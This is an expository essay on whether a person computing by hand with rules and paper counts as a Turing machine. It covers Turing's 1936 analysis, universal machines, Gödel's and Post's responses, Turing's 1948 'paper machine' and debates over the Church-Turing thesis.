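# Whether a person following rules with pencil and paper is a Turing machine

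## Turing machines, universality and the question

A person with squared paper, a pencil and a short table of rules can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, as long as the paper and time last. A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936 to settle a question in logic, and it has since become the usual standard for what counts as computable. Turing modelled the device on someone calculating by hand, but it is less clear whether the machine corresponds to the table of rules, the person who applies it, or the person, table and paper together. It is also easy to confuse the claim that the person is acting as a Turing machine with the much stronger claim that the person can do whatever any Turing machine can.

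### The parts of a Turing machine

In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) compared a man computing a number to a machine with finitely many conditions, now called states, and a tape running through it, which he called "the analogue of paper". The tape is divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite set. The machine scans one square at a time. For each pair of a state and a scanned symbol, the machine's table has one entry that specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move (one square left or right) and the next state. The states and the table, but not the tape, make up the machine's control.

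Definitions of a Turing machine vary in detail, but the variants can compute the same things. The machines in Turing's paper printed the digits of real numbers and, when they worked as intended, never stopped. The version in common use today can halt, and its tape extends in both directions. De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, traces both changes to the logician Emil Post, who revised the definition in 1947.

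A configuration is everything needed to continue a computation, however the machine reached that point. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the state, the position of the scanned square and the contents of the tape. Turing called it the "complete configuration". The step function is the rule that turns each configuration into the next one. The machine's table is finite, while the step function covers infinitely many configurations, because the string on the tape can have any length. But the table is enough to work out the step function in every case, since one step changes at most one symbol, moves the scan by one square, sets the new state and leaves the rest of the tape alone.

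Turing also described machines whose tables leave some moves open, so that an external operator has to choose. He called these choice machines and set them aside. In an ordinary Turing machine, the state and the scanned symbol fully determine the next move.

### A machine with two states

Here is a complete table for a machine with two states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 and 1, where 0 is also the blank.

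| State | Scanning 0 | Scanning 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

The person at the desk starts in state A with blank paper. Each line of the record represents one step and shows the squares visited so far, with the state letter just before the scanned symbol. H marks the halt.

| Steps taken | Configuration | Entry to apply next |
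|---|---|---|
| 0 | A0 | A on 0 |
| 1 | 1B0 | B on 0 |
| 2 | A11 | A on 1 |
| 3 | B011 | B on 0 |
| 4 | A0111 | A on 0 |
| 5 | 1B111 | B on 1 |
| 6 | 11H11 | none |

The run takes six steps and leaves four 1s. At each step the person looks at one square, keeps one letter in mind, finds the entry and follows it. The third and fourth steps each require a blank square to the left of all those visited so far, and the person must have one available.

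Michel (2009), in *The Busy Beaver Competition*, lists the table above as the two-state, two-symbol winner of the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed in 1962. The goal is to find how long a machine with a given number of states can run from a blank tape and still halt, and how many 1s it can leave behind. Each of the table's four entries can hold any of eight instructions (two symbols, two directions, two next states) or the halt, so there are 9⁴ = 6,561 tables of this size. Blanchard and colleagues have confirmed with a computer-checked proof that none of the machines that halt runs for more than six steps.

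The record grows quickly with the number of states. The same work settled it at 47,176,870 steps for five states, where the table has only ten entries. A person applying one entry a second, without sleep, would need about eighteen months.

### Why the tape has no limit and the control does

A device with a fixed number of states and no other storage is a finite automaton. A person who has no paper and can remember only a few states is something like a finite automaton.

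A finite automaton cannot decide whether a row of a's is followed by equally many b's if the rows can be any length. It reads the input once from left to right, changing state as it goes, and has nowhere to write. Suppose it has ten states. Among the rows of one to eleven a's, at least two must leave it in the same state, say the rows of three and eight. It then responds identically to whatever follows them, so if it correctly accepts three a's followed by three b's, it also wrongly accepts eight a's followed by three b's. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer rows. A person with a pencil can do the task for rows of any length by repeatedly crossing off one a and one b, which takes very little memory.

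A tape of fixed length would not solve the problem either, because a machine with such a tape has only finitely many configurations and so amounts to a finite automaton with a great many states. The tape must therefore have no limit. At every moment of a computation that starts from a finite input, only finitely many squares are non-blank, so it is enough to add a fresh sheet of paper whenever the last one is full. Real supplies of paper are finite, but De Mol explains that assuming unlimited tape and time keeps the definition from being too narrow, so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because the paper ran out.

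The control has to be finite because a table with infinitely many entries could list the right answer for every possible input. Every function would then count as computable, including the ones that Turing proved no machine can compute. Turing himself justified the restriction by the limits of human memory.

### Universal machines and Turing completeness

Each machine described so far does one job. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine when that machine's description is on its tape. To put the description there, he needed a way to write a machine's table as a string. In his scheme, state number *i* becomes D followed by *i* copies of A, and symbol number *j* becomes D followed by *j* copies of C. We can number the two states of the worked example 1 and 2, and let the symbols 0 and 1 keep their own numbers. In the example's first entry,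 the machine in state 1 scans 0, writes 1, moves right and goes to state 2. This entry becomes DADDCRDAA, where DA is the current state, D the scanned 0, DC the 1 to write, R the move right and DAA the next state.

The universal machine has the other machine's coded table at one end of its tape and writes out that machine's configurations one after another. It marks the state and scanned symbol in the latest configuration, compares them with the coded entries until it finds a match, and copies out a new configuration with the changes that entry specifies. It then repeats the process. This requires only comparing, marking, copying and erasing strings, all of which a person can do.

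The table of a universal machine can also be short. The annotated bibliography *The 3x+1 Problem* records universal machines with seven states and four symbols, and with four states and six symbols. A table for the second size has at most 24 entries and would fit on a postcard. Small universal machines are slow, though. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2011) say that many of them need time on the order of *t*⁴ log² *t* to imitate *t* steps of another machine. The best previously known bound for these machines was exponential.

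The two-state machine is not universal, and no other choice of entries would make it so. Neary and Woods credit Pavlotskaya and Kudlek with proofs that no machine with two states and two symbols is universal if one of its entries serves only for halting, as B on 1 does in the worked example. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), this is because a general method exists for deciding whether machines of this size halt. No such method exists for Turing machines in general, so none exists for a universal machine that halts exactly when the machine it imitates halts. Such a machine therefore cannot be this small. Kudlek also classified the sets of strings that two-state, two-symbol machines can recognise. A finite automaton could recognise all of them except the one from the task with equal numbers of a's and b's. A limitless tape is therefore necessary for universality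 but far from sufficient.

A system is Turing complete if it can compute every function a Turing machine can, under a fixed way of writing inputs and reading outputs. This condition is necessary because a tape holds only marks, and a machine computes a function on integers only under some convention for reading those marks as integers. Michel, for example, treats the string on the tape at the start as a code for one integer and the string left when the machine halts as a code for another.

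The term "Turing complete" can apply to a family of machines or to a single machine. The family of all Turing machines is Turing complete because, for each computable function, some member computes it. A universal machine is Turing complete by itself because its tape can hold whatever its table lacks for a given job.

Someone who does nothing but follow the two-state table is, in a legitimate sense, acting as a Turing machine, and starting from blank paper will write four 1s and stop. The stronger claim, that the person can do whatever any Turing machine can, requires more. Either the person must be able to follow any table, with a new card for each job, or the card must always carry the table of a universal machine, with the description of each job written on the paper along with the data.

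### What has the property

There is no serious doubt that people can do this, at least in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions that a procedure must meet for logicians to call it an effective method. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If carried out without error, it gives the result in a finite number of steps. A person can carry it out, in practice or in principle, using only paper and pencil. It requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person. Before electronic machines, many thousands of people in business, government and research did this kind of work for a living, under the job title "computer".

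The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church advanced independently in the mid-1930s, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The case of the person at the desk requires only the converse, that every Turing machine's table is an effective method. This is easy to show because the table is already a finite list of exact instructions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a human being can work through it without any insight, and will reach an answer if the machine halts with one.

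So the power of a universal machine is present somewhere at the desk, granted enough paper and time. There are three candidates for what has it:

- The rules have it. A table, or a set of written rules of any other sort, is Turing complete in its own right, and the person merely carries out what is already there.
- The person who follows the rules has it. On this view universality is an ability to apply whatever table comes along, and the card and the paper are equipment.
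- The person, the rules and the paper have it together, with fresh paper arriving as the work requires, and no one of them has it alone.

Turing's definition alone is not enough to decide between these, because its parts do not correspond neatly to the objects on the desk. In the machine, the states and the table form one unit, the control, but at the desk the table is on a card and the current state, the letter A or B, is in someone's head. If the person records each configuration in full, as in the run above, the state letter is on the paper too and need not be kept in the head.

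## Turing's analysis of a person calculating

In section 9 of his 1936 paper, Turing argued in two ways that his machines can do the work of a person calculating. In one version the current state is in the person's head, and in the other it is on the paper. He asked what a person can possibly do while computing a number, and broke the answer into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. Both arguments support the Church-Turing thesis itself, not its easy converse. Turing conceded that every argument for the thesis is fundamentally an appeal to intuition.

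### What the human computer does

In Turing's argument, a person calculates on paper ruled in squares, like a child's arithmetic book. To add 47 and 85, for example, the person writes one number above the other and adds the columns from right to left.

| Column | Digits seen | In mind | Digit written | In mind afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 and 5 | nothing to carry | 2 | carry one |
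| Tens | 4 and 8 | carry one | 3 | carry one |
| Hundreds | none | carry one | 1 | nothing to carry |
| Thousands | none | nothing to carry | stop | |

Turing began by replacing the sheet with a strip one square wide, because he held that a calculation never needs the second dimension. In the addition, we can cut the sheet into columns and lay them end to end, so that the two digits and the space for the answer become three neighbouring squares. His student Robin Gandy later complained that Turing had argued this point "much too briefly". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gandy did not find it obvious that a calculation in two or three dimensions keeps its "local" character on a tape. If someone copies a sheet a thousand squares wide onto a strip row by row, two squares that touched vertically end up a thousand squares apart. A machine can still get from one to the other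 by small moves, using marks to keep its place, so for ordinary squared paper the strip only makes the calculation slower.

The person uses only finitely many different symbols. Turing argued that if there were infinitely many, some would differ too slightly for anyone to tell apart, because every symbol has to fit in a square of the same size. The restriction has little effect, because a string of symbols can always replace a new one. For example, we write seventeen with the two digits of 17 instead of a special sign.

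There is also a limit, which Turing called B, to the number of squares the person can observe at one moment. To see more, the person has to look again. As evidence, Turing pointed out that we cannot tell a row of sixteen nines from a row of fifteen at a glance.

Each simple operation changes at most one symbol, on a square that the person is observing. The person can also look at different squares, but each must be within a fixed number of squares, L, of one observed just before. Turing answered the objection that people jump straight to places they have marked. If the marks are single symbols, there can be only finitely many such places, and we can count them among the observed squares. If the marks are strings of symbols, finding the right place is no longer a simple operation. A reader can find Theorem 12 in a paper at a glance, but finding Theorem 157767733443477 would require comparing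 numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil, and a machine can do that too.

The last two premises concern the person's mind. One is that the observed symbols and the person's current "state of mind" together determine what the person does next and the next state of mind. The other is that only finitely many states of mind need to be taken into account. The addition requires two, "nothing to carry" and "carry one". On the strip, it has B = 3 and L = 3 and uses eleven symbols, counting the blank.

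### A machine that does the person's work

Turing then described a machine that has one state for each of the person's states of mind and scans B squares at once, as the person does. For every combination of state and scanned symbols, its table lists the operation the person would carry out and the state that would follow. In the addition, each of the two upper squares holds a digit or a blank, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 pairs. With two states of mind, the table has 242 entries.

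This is not quite a Turing machine, which scans one square and moves one square at a time. Turing said only that the difference was not very essential and that an ordinary machine could compute the same sequence. Such a machine can scan the squares in turn and use its state to record what it has scanned. Suppose we lay out the strip so that a machine moving left meets the upper digit of the units column, then the lower digit, then the answer square, and then the tens column in the same order. The machine starts in a state for "nothing to carry", scans the 7, and moves left in a state for "seven so far". There it scans the 5 and moves left in a state for "twelve". On the answer square it writes 2, then moves left and enters the state for "carry one".

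The machine needs two states for starting a column. It needs twelve more for after it has read the upper digit. Eleven of these are for the running totals from 0 to 10, and one is for a blank with nothing carried, so that the machine can detect the end of the sum. It needs another twenty states for the totals from 0 to 19. The person's two states of mind become 34 machine states, which is still a finite number. The method works for any values of B and L. If the observed squares are scattered along the tape, the machine can mark them with special symbols and move from one to the next.

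Gandy said that Turing had "outlined a proof" of a theorem. The theorem is that if the premises capture everything essential to human computing, then some Turing machine can do the work of any human computer. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg restated the analysis as four axioms in 2008, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, a proof from axioms convinces only those who accept the axioms as a satisfactory account of the subject. The premises might be true because they describe the limits of human senses and minds, or because they are part of the idea of an effective method, whoever carries it out. Which reason is right matters little for the premises about symbols and squares, but for the premise about states of mind it determines how strong the best-known objection to Turing's argument is.

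### Whether the states of mind are finite in number

Turing gave two reasons for allowing only finitely many states of mind. One was the general limit on human memory. The other was that if there were infinitely many states, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the person would confuse them. He also used this second argument for symbols, but it is weaker for states of mind. A symbol has to fit in a square, and Turing did not say what similarly confines a state of mind, apart from the limits of memory.

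His other reason was that the person can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more on the tape. Someone who adds a long list of numbers mentally must remember the running total, which could be any number, so there is no limit to how many states of mind the job might require. If the person writes the total down, they need to remember only the carry and their place in the routine. This reason doesn't depend on the size of human memory, but it assumes that the person can write down whatever matters in a state of mind.

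The argument holds however much a single state of mind contains. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the person can see only finitely many arrangements of symbols at a glance, so a finite table can list every response that a given state of mind would produce. In the addition, this table has 121 rows for each state.

The logician Kurt Gödel objected to the premise that a person calculating has only finitely many states of mind. He had found Church's definition of calculability thoroughly unsatisfactory, and Turing's analysis had won him over. Yet in a short note of 1972, which Chen (2022) quotes at length in *Intuition and Ingenuity*, he claimed to have found a "philosophical error" in that analysis. Gödel took Turing to be arguing that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. He replied that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". People come to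 understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they keep acquiring new ones. So although the number of distinguishable states of mind may be finite at each stage, it may grow towards infinity in the course of a procedure.

Gödel's example was set theory, where mathematicians keep forming stronger axioms about infinite sets. He did not claim that this process was already a procedure more powerful than a Turing machine. He admitted that nobody understood it well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure, and that a procedure people could actually carry out would require a substantial advance in our understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics.

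Gödel was more explicit with the philosopher Hao Wang. He said Turing's argument would be valid if there is no mind separate from matter and the brain works basically like a digital computer. He thought the second assumption very likely. He was also willing to replace it with the claim that physical laws, in their observable consequences, have a finite limit of precision, which he regarded as practically certain. Such a limit would bound the number of distinguishable brain states, roughly as the size of the square bounds the number of distinguishable symbols. But Gödel rejected the first assumption, which he called a prejudice of our time. Chen concludes that Gödel accepted some version of Turing's limits for the brain but not for the mind. People who do not share Gödel's view of mind and matter therefore have much less reason to doubt the premise.

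Judson Webb, who wrote the introduction to the note for Gödel's *Collected Works*, defended Turing on other grounds. He thought Turing was analysing what it takes to remember something effectively during a computation, such as a symbol or the number of times one has been through a subroutine. A person or a machine can do this only by changing from one distinguishable state to another. Our states of mind may contain far more than a machine's, but the only ones that matter to the computation are those that its symbols and processes put us into. Webb therefore thought that a growing number of states was a less serious threat to Turing's argument than a state in which someone could use the meaning of an abstract term to do what no manipulation of symbols could. Chen agrees that the possibility of such a state is the real issue, but thinks Webb was too quick to suppose that extra symbols on a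 universal machine's tape could make up for complicated states in so many cases.

Wang also doubted that the number of states was crucial, and asked whether the mind develops in a computable way. If some rule produces each stage of the mind from the one before, a single machine can follow that rule through all the stages, however many there are. Endless growth would give the mind more power than a Turing machine only if no such rule existed.

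There is also good evidence that Gödel misread Turing. The 1936 paper defines an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, called δ, whose *n*th figure is 1 if *n* is the code number of a machine that never stops producing figures of its own sequence, and 0 otherwise. Turing proved that no machine can compute δ. But he added that, for all anyone knew, people might be able to calculate as many of its figures as they liked, though "not by a uniform process". After enough figures, they would need an essentially new method to get more. This is very close to the development that Gödel accused him of disregarding.

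Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, connects this passage with letters that Turing wrote to the mathematician Max Newman in about 1940. Turing imagined machines that each allowed a different set of proofs, and said that choosing a suitable one takes intuition. Copeland calls the resulting view the "multi-machine picture", in which each stage of a developing mind is equivalent to some Turing machine, but the machine differs from stage to stage. Copeland and the philosopher Oron Shagrir again used the passage about δ to defend Turing in *Turing versus Gödel on computability and the mind* (2013). On their reading, Turing never held that the mind as a whole is limited to what one machine can do.

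The American logician Stephen Kleene made the point most relevant to a person following written rules. An algorithm's instructions are fixed in advance, and it must be possible to communicate all of them in a finite message before the work begins. He dismissed Gödel's unlimited states of mind as "pie in the sky". Chen objects that Gödel was not disputing Turing's definition of an algorithm, only asking whether people have effective procedures that are not algorithms. That seems right, but it also means that the objection does not affect the case of a person following rules. Someone who acts on a new idea is no longer following the rules. Someone who adds numbers for years may come to understand arithmetic much better, but as long as they stick to the rules for addition, they will write the same digits as on the first day.

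### One step at a sitting

Turing's other version of the argument dispenses with states of mind. The person, Turing observed, can always break off, go away and forget all about the work, provided there is a note of instructions explaining how to continue. He then imagined someone who works in such a desultory way that they never do more than one step at a sitting. A sitting goes like this:

1. The person reads the note and looks at the part of the tape it refers to.
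2. The person carries out one step, as the note directs.
3. The person writes a new note for the next sitting.
4. The person leaves and forgets everything.

The note replaces the state of mind. For the two-state machine described earlier, the note for state A could contain instructions to write 1, to move right if the square held 0 and left if it held 1, and then to leave the note for state B. But someone who has forgotten everything will not know the wording of the note for B. Quoting that note in full inside the note for A will not help, because the note for B would have to quote the note for A in turn, and the quotations would never end.

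One simple solution is to pin the table to the wall, so that the note need only be the letter A or B. The other is to copy the whole table into every note, along with the current letter, which is the only part that changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes each note as a tiny program that carries out one step and also writes the program for the next. Either way, the rules and the current state are both on paper.

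The person also has to know which square to look at. If the squares were numbered, the numbers would eventually become too long to recognize at a glance, like the one in Turing's example of Theorem 157767733443477, so it is better to put a movable mark on the tape.

Turing combined the symbols on the tape and the note into a single string, with a special mark between them, and called it the "state formula". It is in effect a configuration written by the person. The state formula before a step determines the one after it. Turing assumed that an axiom in the standard symbolic logic of the time could express the rules connecting the two. He had already argued that a machine can find every provable formula of that logic. So a machine can also write down the successive state formulas and from them compute the number.

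This argument requires that a fixed rule for getting from one note to the next can be stated. It does not require a finite number of possible notes, since Turing set no limit on a note's length. According to Webb, the logician Solomon Feferman thought that Gödel accepted this argument and rejected only the one about states of mind. Chen finds the division artificial, because Turing presented the argument from notes as a modification of the other one, and Gödel did not single out either. The division would not help Gödel's idea of a developing mind in any case. If the person wrote some notes from fresh insight rather than by a fixed rule, Turing's assumption would be false and the argument would not apply.

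A person following rules therefore need not remember anything from one step to the next, so a different person could do each step. Within a step, the person has to keep the instruction in mind while looking for the square, but this takes only a little memory, and the amount does not grow with the length of the computation. The five-state busy beaver run could be divided among some 47 million people, each working for a few seconds. They would only have to read the notes, recognise the symbols and follow the instructions, without knowing what the others had done or what the work was for.

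This is a difficulty for the idea that universality belongs to the person who follows the rules. No single person in such a relay carries out the whole computation. Each person needs only the ability to carry out whatever single step a note prescribes. Only the writing on the tape and in the notes lasts from one sitting to the next, but it does nothing on its own, so the computation stops if nobody comes to the desk.

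### The paper machine

Turing returned to the human computer in *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that one can get the effect of a computing machine by writing down rules of procedure and asking a man to carry them out. He called the combination of the man and the written instructions a "paper machine", and added that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine" (quoted in Łupkowski 2019, *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*).

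The two sentences describe slightly different things. A paper machine is a person together with one set of instructions, so it corresponds to a Turing machine with one particular table. When Turing called the man a universal machine, he did not mention any particular instructions. This man can become any paper machine, depending on which instructions he receives. Turing therefore attributed universality to a man who already has writing materials and is under orders.

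The words "in effect" limit the claim to results. Given the same instructions and data, the man will end up with the same symbols on the paper as the machine would, even if he works slowly or is bored or thinking about something else. The claim does not imply anything about how his brain works or whether all his thinking is computation. Turing did believe that machinery could imitate a great deal of human thought, and much of the report is about how, but he needed other arguments for that. He also did not mean that a real clerk never makes a mistake or runs out of paper.

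"Strict discipline" is a condition on how the man behaves. He has to do exactly what the instructions require, even if he sees a shortcut or thinks the instructions are foolish. He also has to carry on until he reaches an instruction to stop, since a man who obeys perfectly for an hour and then quits has not done the work of a machine that needs two hours. Discipline therefore excludes most of what a person could contribute, but it requires him to keep applying the table, which is not itself an instruction in the table.

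Elsewhere in the report, in a passage that Chen quotes, Turing wrote that intelligence requires "initiative" as well as discipline, and that an infant's mind must acquire both to become intelligent. He hoped to discover the nature of initiative and copy it in machines, but the man needs only discipline to be, in effect, a universal machine.

Turing himself tried out a paper machine at chess. In 1948 he and the economist David Champernowne devised rules for choosing moves, which became known as Turochamp. Łupkowski reports that each move took about half an hour to calculate by hand. A record survives of a game that Turing played against a colleague named Glennie, working through the rules on paper. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later played against the same rules and described the moves as decent and not merely legal.

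The 1948 report ends with a chess experiment. Two rather poor chess players, A and C, are in separate rooms, and a third man, B, operates the paper machine. Turing recommended that B be both a mathematician and a chess player so that he could work the machine fairly fast. C plays a game without being told whether the opponent is A or the paper machine, and Turing expected that C might find it quite difficult to tell. He described this as an idealised version of an experiment he had done.

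B's knowledge of chess only helps him do the calculations faster. A paper machine is supposed to need no insight from its operator, so this knowledge must not affect the choice of move, and B has to play the move the rules produce even if he can see that it is a blunder. The standard of play therefore comes from the rules, even though B does all the work. A machine that plays chess need not be universal. B would be universal, in Turing's sense, because he could put the chess rules away and follow any other set of instructions just as obediently.

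## Church, Post and whether the thesis is about people or machines

Turing started from a person and described a machine that could do that person's work, whereas Church started from the machine when he reviewed the paper for *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1937. In his summary, a sequence of 0s and 1s is computable if someone could design a "computing machine" that occupies a finite space, has working parts of finite size and can write down any desired number of terms, given enough time. Turing had restricted the machine further for convenience, but Church thought these restrictions obviously caused no loss of generality. In particular, he wrote, a human calculator who has pencil, paper and explicit instructions "can be regarded as a kind of Turing machine".

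Church introduced the name "Turing machine" in this sentence, and scholars still disagree about what the sentence shows. Turing treated the machine as a model of the person, whereas Church, at least here, treated the person as an example of a machine.

### What Church changed

Church left out Turing's argument about squares and states of mind, and he required the machine to occupy a finite space and have parts of finite size. Turing's 1936 paper states neither condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The condition on space needs a generous reading. If the space had to hold all the paper, ruled into squares as usual, the machine would be no more powerful than a finite automaton. It would eventually repeat the same block of digits for ever, so it could compute one third but not π. Presumably Church meant the space that the working parts take up, or the space in use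 by the time a given digit appears, which is always finite but has no upper limit.

Church mentions the person only as an example, but the example is the most persuasive part of his argument. In his next sentence, which begins "It is thus immediately clear", he concludes that Turing's computability amounts to effectiveness in the ordinary sense. This inference seems to rest on the human calculator. A reader who knows only that a machine has finite parts has no particular reason to think it can carry out every effective method, but a clerk with instructions plainly can, and Church had just counted the clerk as a Turing machine.

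Church considered this immediacy the advantage of Turing's definition over two others, general recursiveness and λ-definability, which pick out the same functions. A function is general recursive if its values can be derived from a set of equations, and λ-definable if they can be obtained by repeated substitution in a notation Church had invented. Both definitions were easier to build into a system of symbolic logic, but seeing that they captured effectiveness required proving some theorems first.

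### Post's worker

While Turing's paper was in press, Emil Post, who later revised the definition of a Turing machine, independently arrived at almost the same analysis. Post (1936), in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, describes a worker who moves along an endless row of boxes. Each box is either empty or marked with a single stroke, and the worker is in one box at a time. The worker can mark an empty box, erase a mark, move one box to the right or left, and check whether the current box is marked.

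A fixed list of numbered directions tells the worker which of these acts to perform and which direction to follow next. Post suggested representing a positive integer *n* by marking the first *n* boxes to the right of a starting point. With that convention, four directions are enough to add one to any number:

1. Move to the box on the right, then follow direction 2.
2. If the box has a mark, follow direction 1. If it is empty, follow direction 3.
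3. Mark the box, then follow direction 4.
4. Stop.

Given the number 2, the worker moves right three times, finds the third box empty, marks it and stops, leaving three marks. Post did not mention states of mind. The number of the current direction replaces Turing's state and is all the worker has to remember.

In a footnote, Post added that, besides performing the five acts, the worker must be capable of "otherwise following the directions". This ability can't itself be one of the directions, because a worker without it couldn't follow that direction either. Turing made a similar demand in 1948, when he required his man with paper and pencil to be under strict discipline.

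Post was also uneasy about the endless row of boxes. An outside agency has to set the problem by marking boxes, and it could not supply infinitely many boxes any more than it could mark infinitely many. He proposed that the agency supply a finite strip and that the worker have a further operation for extending it. In a final version, the worker would therefore make new boxes by following the directions.

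Post's 1936 paper has no counterpart to Turing's universal machine, but he had one in his notes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later explained that he had devised a corresponding "complete normal system" in the early 1920s.

### A hypothesis or a definition

In 1936 Church proposed defining an effectively calculable function as a recursive one. Post objected to calling this a definition and regarded it as a working hypothesis. He wanted his own formulation, the worker in the boxes, to have a certain logical power and, within its restricted field, "psychological fidelity". He planned to follow it with wider and wider formulations of what a problem solver might do, and to show that each reduces to it. A wider formulation might allow several kinds of mark, or movable pointers that the worker carries from box to box. Post thought that if this programme succeeded, the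 hypothesis would become a natural law.

Post had a good reason to object to defining "method" as "recursive procedure". Church had proved that no recursive procedure can solve certain problems. Under that definition, we learn nothing from his proof about methods that the definition leaves out. To conclude that people have no way at all to solve these problems by following a method, we need the further claim that every method they could follow is recursive, and this might be false. Post thought that Church and others had already carried the identification of methods with recursive procedures well past the stage of a working hypothesis. But he wrote that calling it a definition hid "a fundamental discovery in the limitations of the mathematicizing power of Homo Sapiens" and blinded people to the need to keep verifying it.

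Church replied in a short review printed below his review of Turing. He argued that nobody had exactly defined effectiveness in the ordinary sense, so a hypothesis about it has no exact meaning either. He suggested defining effectiveness as computability by "an arbitrary machine, subject to restrictions of finiteness". This seemed to him an adequate representation of the ordinary notion, and it would remove the need for a working hypothesis.

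The reply is less decisive than it looks, because people can test a claim about an inexact notion if they agree about enough cases. Mathematicians had recently done so. In the 1920s they could still hope that the calculable functions were just the primitive recursive ones, a class that covers addition, multiplication and most of ordinary arithmetic. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside this class that a person can plainly calculate by rule. This showed that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive, even though nobody yet had an exact definition of "calculable".

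Church's proposal to define effectiveness by what arbitrary finite machines can compute also leaves a hypothesis to be proved, namely that Turing machines can compute everything those machines can. Church took this to be obvious, and hardly anyone tried to prove it for more than forty years.

### Machines that do many things at once

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1980 Turing's student Gandy distinguished Turing's thesis about human calculation from what he called Thesis M, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. Turing's argument does not establish Thesis M, because it is about a person who changes one symbol at a time, and a machine might change any number at once.

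A standard example is John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every tick, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells are dead at the next tick. Suppose three live cells form a horizontal row. At the next tick, the two end cells die and the cells above and below the middle one come alive, making a vertical row. Four cells have changed at once, and in a larger pattern millions could.

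A person with two sheets of squared paper can still get the same result eventually. For the row of three, only fifteen cells are live or next to a live one. The person checks these one by one on the old sheet and writes each result on the new sheet, so that early results don't affect later counts. This works because each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours.

Gandy made this kind of dependence a general condition. He stated four principles, including that a machine consists of parts of a limited number of types, and that the surroundings of each part determine how it changes. He justified such conditions by physics, since the parts of a machine cannot be indefinitely small and no signal can travel indefinitely fast. He then proved that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a device obeying all four principles can. Szabó (2017), in *Human and Machine Computation*, notes that Gandy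 showed the Game of Life to be one such device.

The theorem leaves open whether every discrete, deterministic machine obeys the principles. Gandy excluded analogue machines and imaginary Newtonian ones with rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. The accelerating Turing machine, an imaginary device that differs from an ordinary Turing machine only in its timing, shows why limits on speed matter. It takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over the second, a quarter over the third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two moments. To find out whether some other machine ever halts, it writes 0 on an answer square, imitates that machine, and changes the 0 to 1 if the imitation halts. After two moments the square shows whether the other machine halts, which no ordinary Turing machine can determine in every case.

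Nobody expects to build this device, but the mathematician István Németi and colleagues have described a computer that would use gravity's effect on the passage of time for a similar purpose. They argue that it does not conflict with accepted physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a deterministic machine that falls outside Gandy's principles, and says it is an open question whether any real physical system can compute something a Turing machine cannot.

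Shagrir reports in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* that Sieg, who worked on computation by humans, sorted Turing's premises into three kinds in 1997. Determinacy means that the next step is completely fixed, boundedness covers the limits on symbols and states of mind, and locality covers the limits on what the person can change and where they can look next.

Gandy kept something like boundedness and locality but let changes happen everywhere at once. Sieg later found axioms general enough to cover both the person and the parallel machine. Szabó, who wrote his dissertation under Sieg, explains that the axioms apply to configurations much more varied than strings of symbols, and that a Turing machine can still compute whatever a system satisfying them can. Under these axioms, the person and the parallel machine are instances of one structure, although the person's limits come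 from human senses and memory and the machine's from physics.

### Copeland against Hodges

The historical dispute is about which of these theses Church and Turing held. It grew partly out of a phrase by Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who wrote that Turing had discovered a universal machine that could take over the work of any machine. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that this should have read "any Turing machine".

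Copeland, who makes his case at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the problem Turing set out to solve. This was the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, of finding a method to decide whether any given formula of a standard logical system is provable. Logicians wanted a method that people could carry out. Shagrir, who agrees with Copeland about the 1930s, observes that a machine using a procedure no human could follow would not have counted as a solution.

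Copeland then quotes Turing's writing from 1936 to about 1950. In 1936 Turing wrote that computing is "normally done by writing certain symbols on paper". In his 1945 design for an electronic computer, he described the problems it could solve as a subset of those solvable by "human clerical labour, working to fixed rules, and without understanding". In about 1950 he told programmers that electronic computers were meant to carry out any rule-of-thumb process that a disciplined but unintelligent human operator could have done. In 1947 he made sweeping claims about "machine processes", but he had explained a few pages earlier that he meant processes for the kind of machine in his 1936 paper.

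Hodges's 2006 essay *Did Church and Turing Have a Thesis about Machines?* argues that they did. His main evidence is Church's review. In *Alan Turing*, Hodges (2007) reasons that Church must have meant machines in general by "computing machine", because his readers had never heard of Turing machines. He takes the words "arbitrary machine" in Church's review of Post as confirmation. Turing apparently never objected, although Church was supervising his doctorate at Princeton, and Church repeated the summary in 1940. Turing's own doctoral thesis characterises computable operations as those a machine could carry out, with no warning that this might differ from what a person could do. Hodges adds that Turing's 1948 report moves freely between people and physical devices, even calling a person with instructions a "paper machine".

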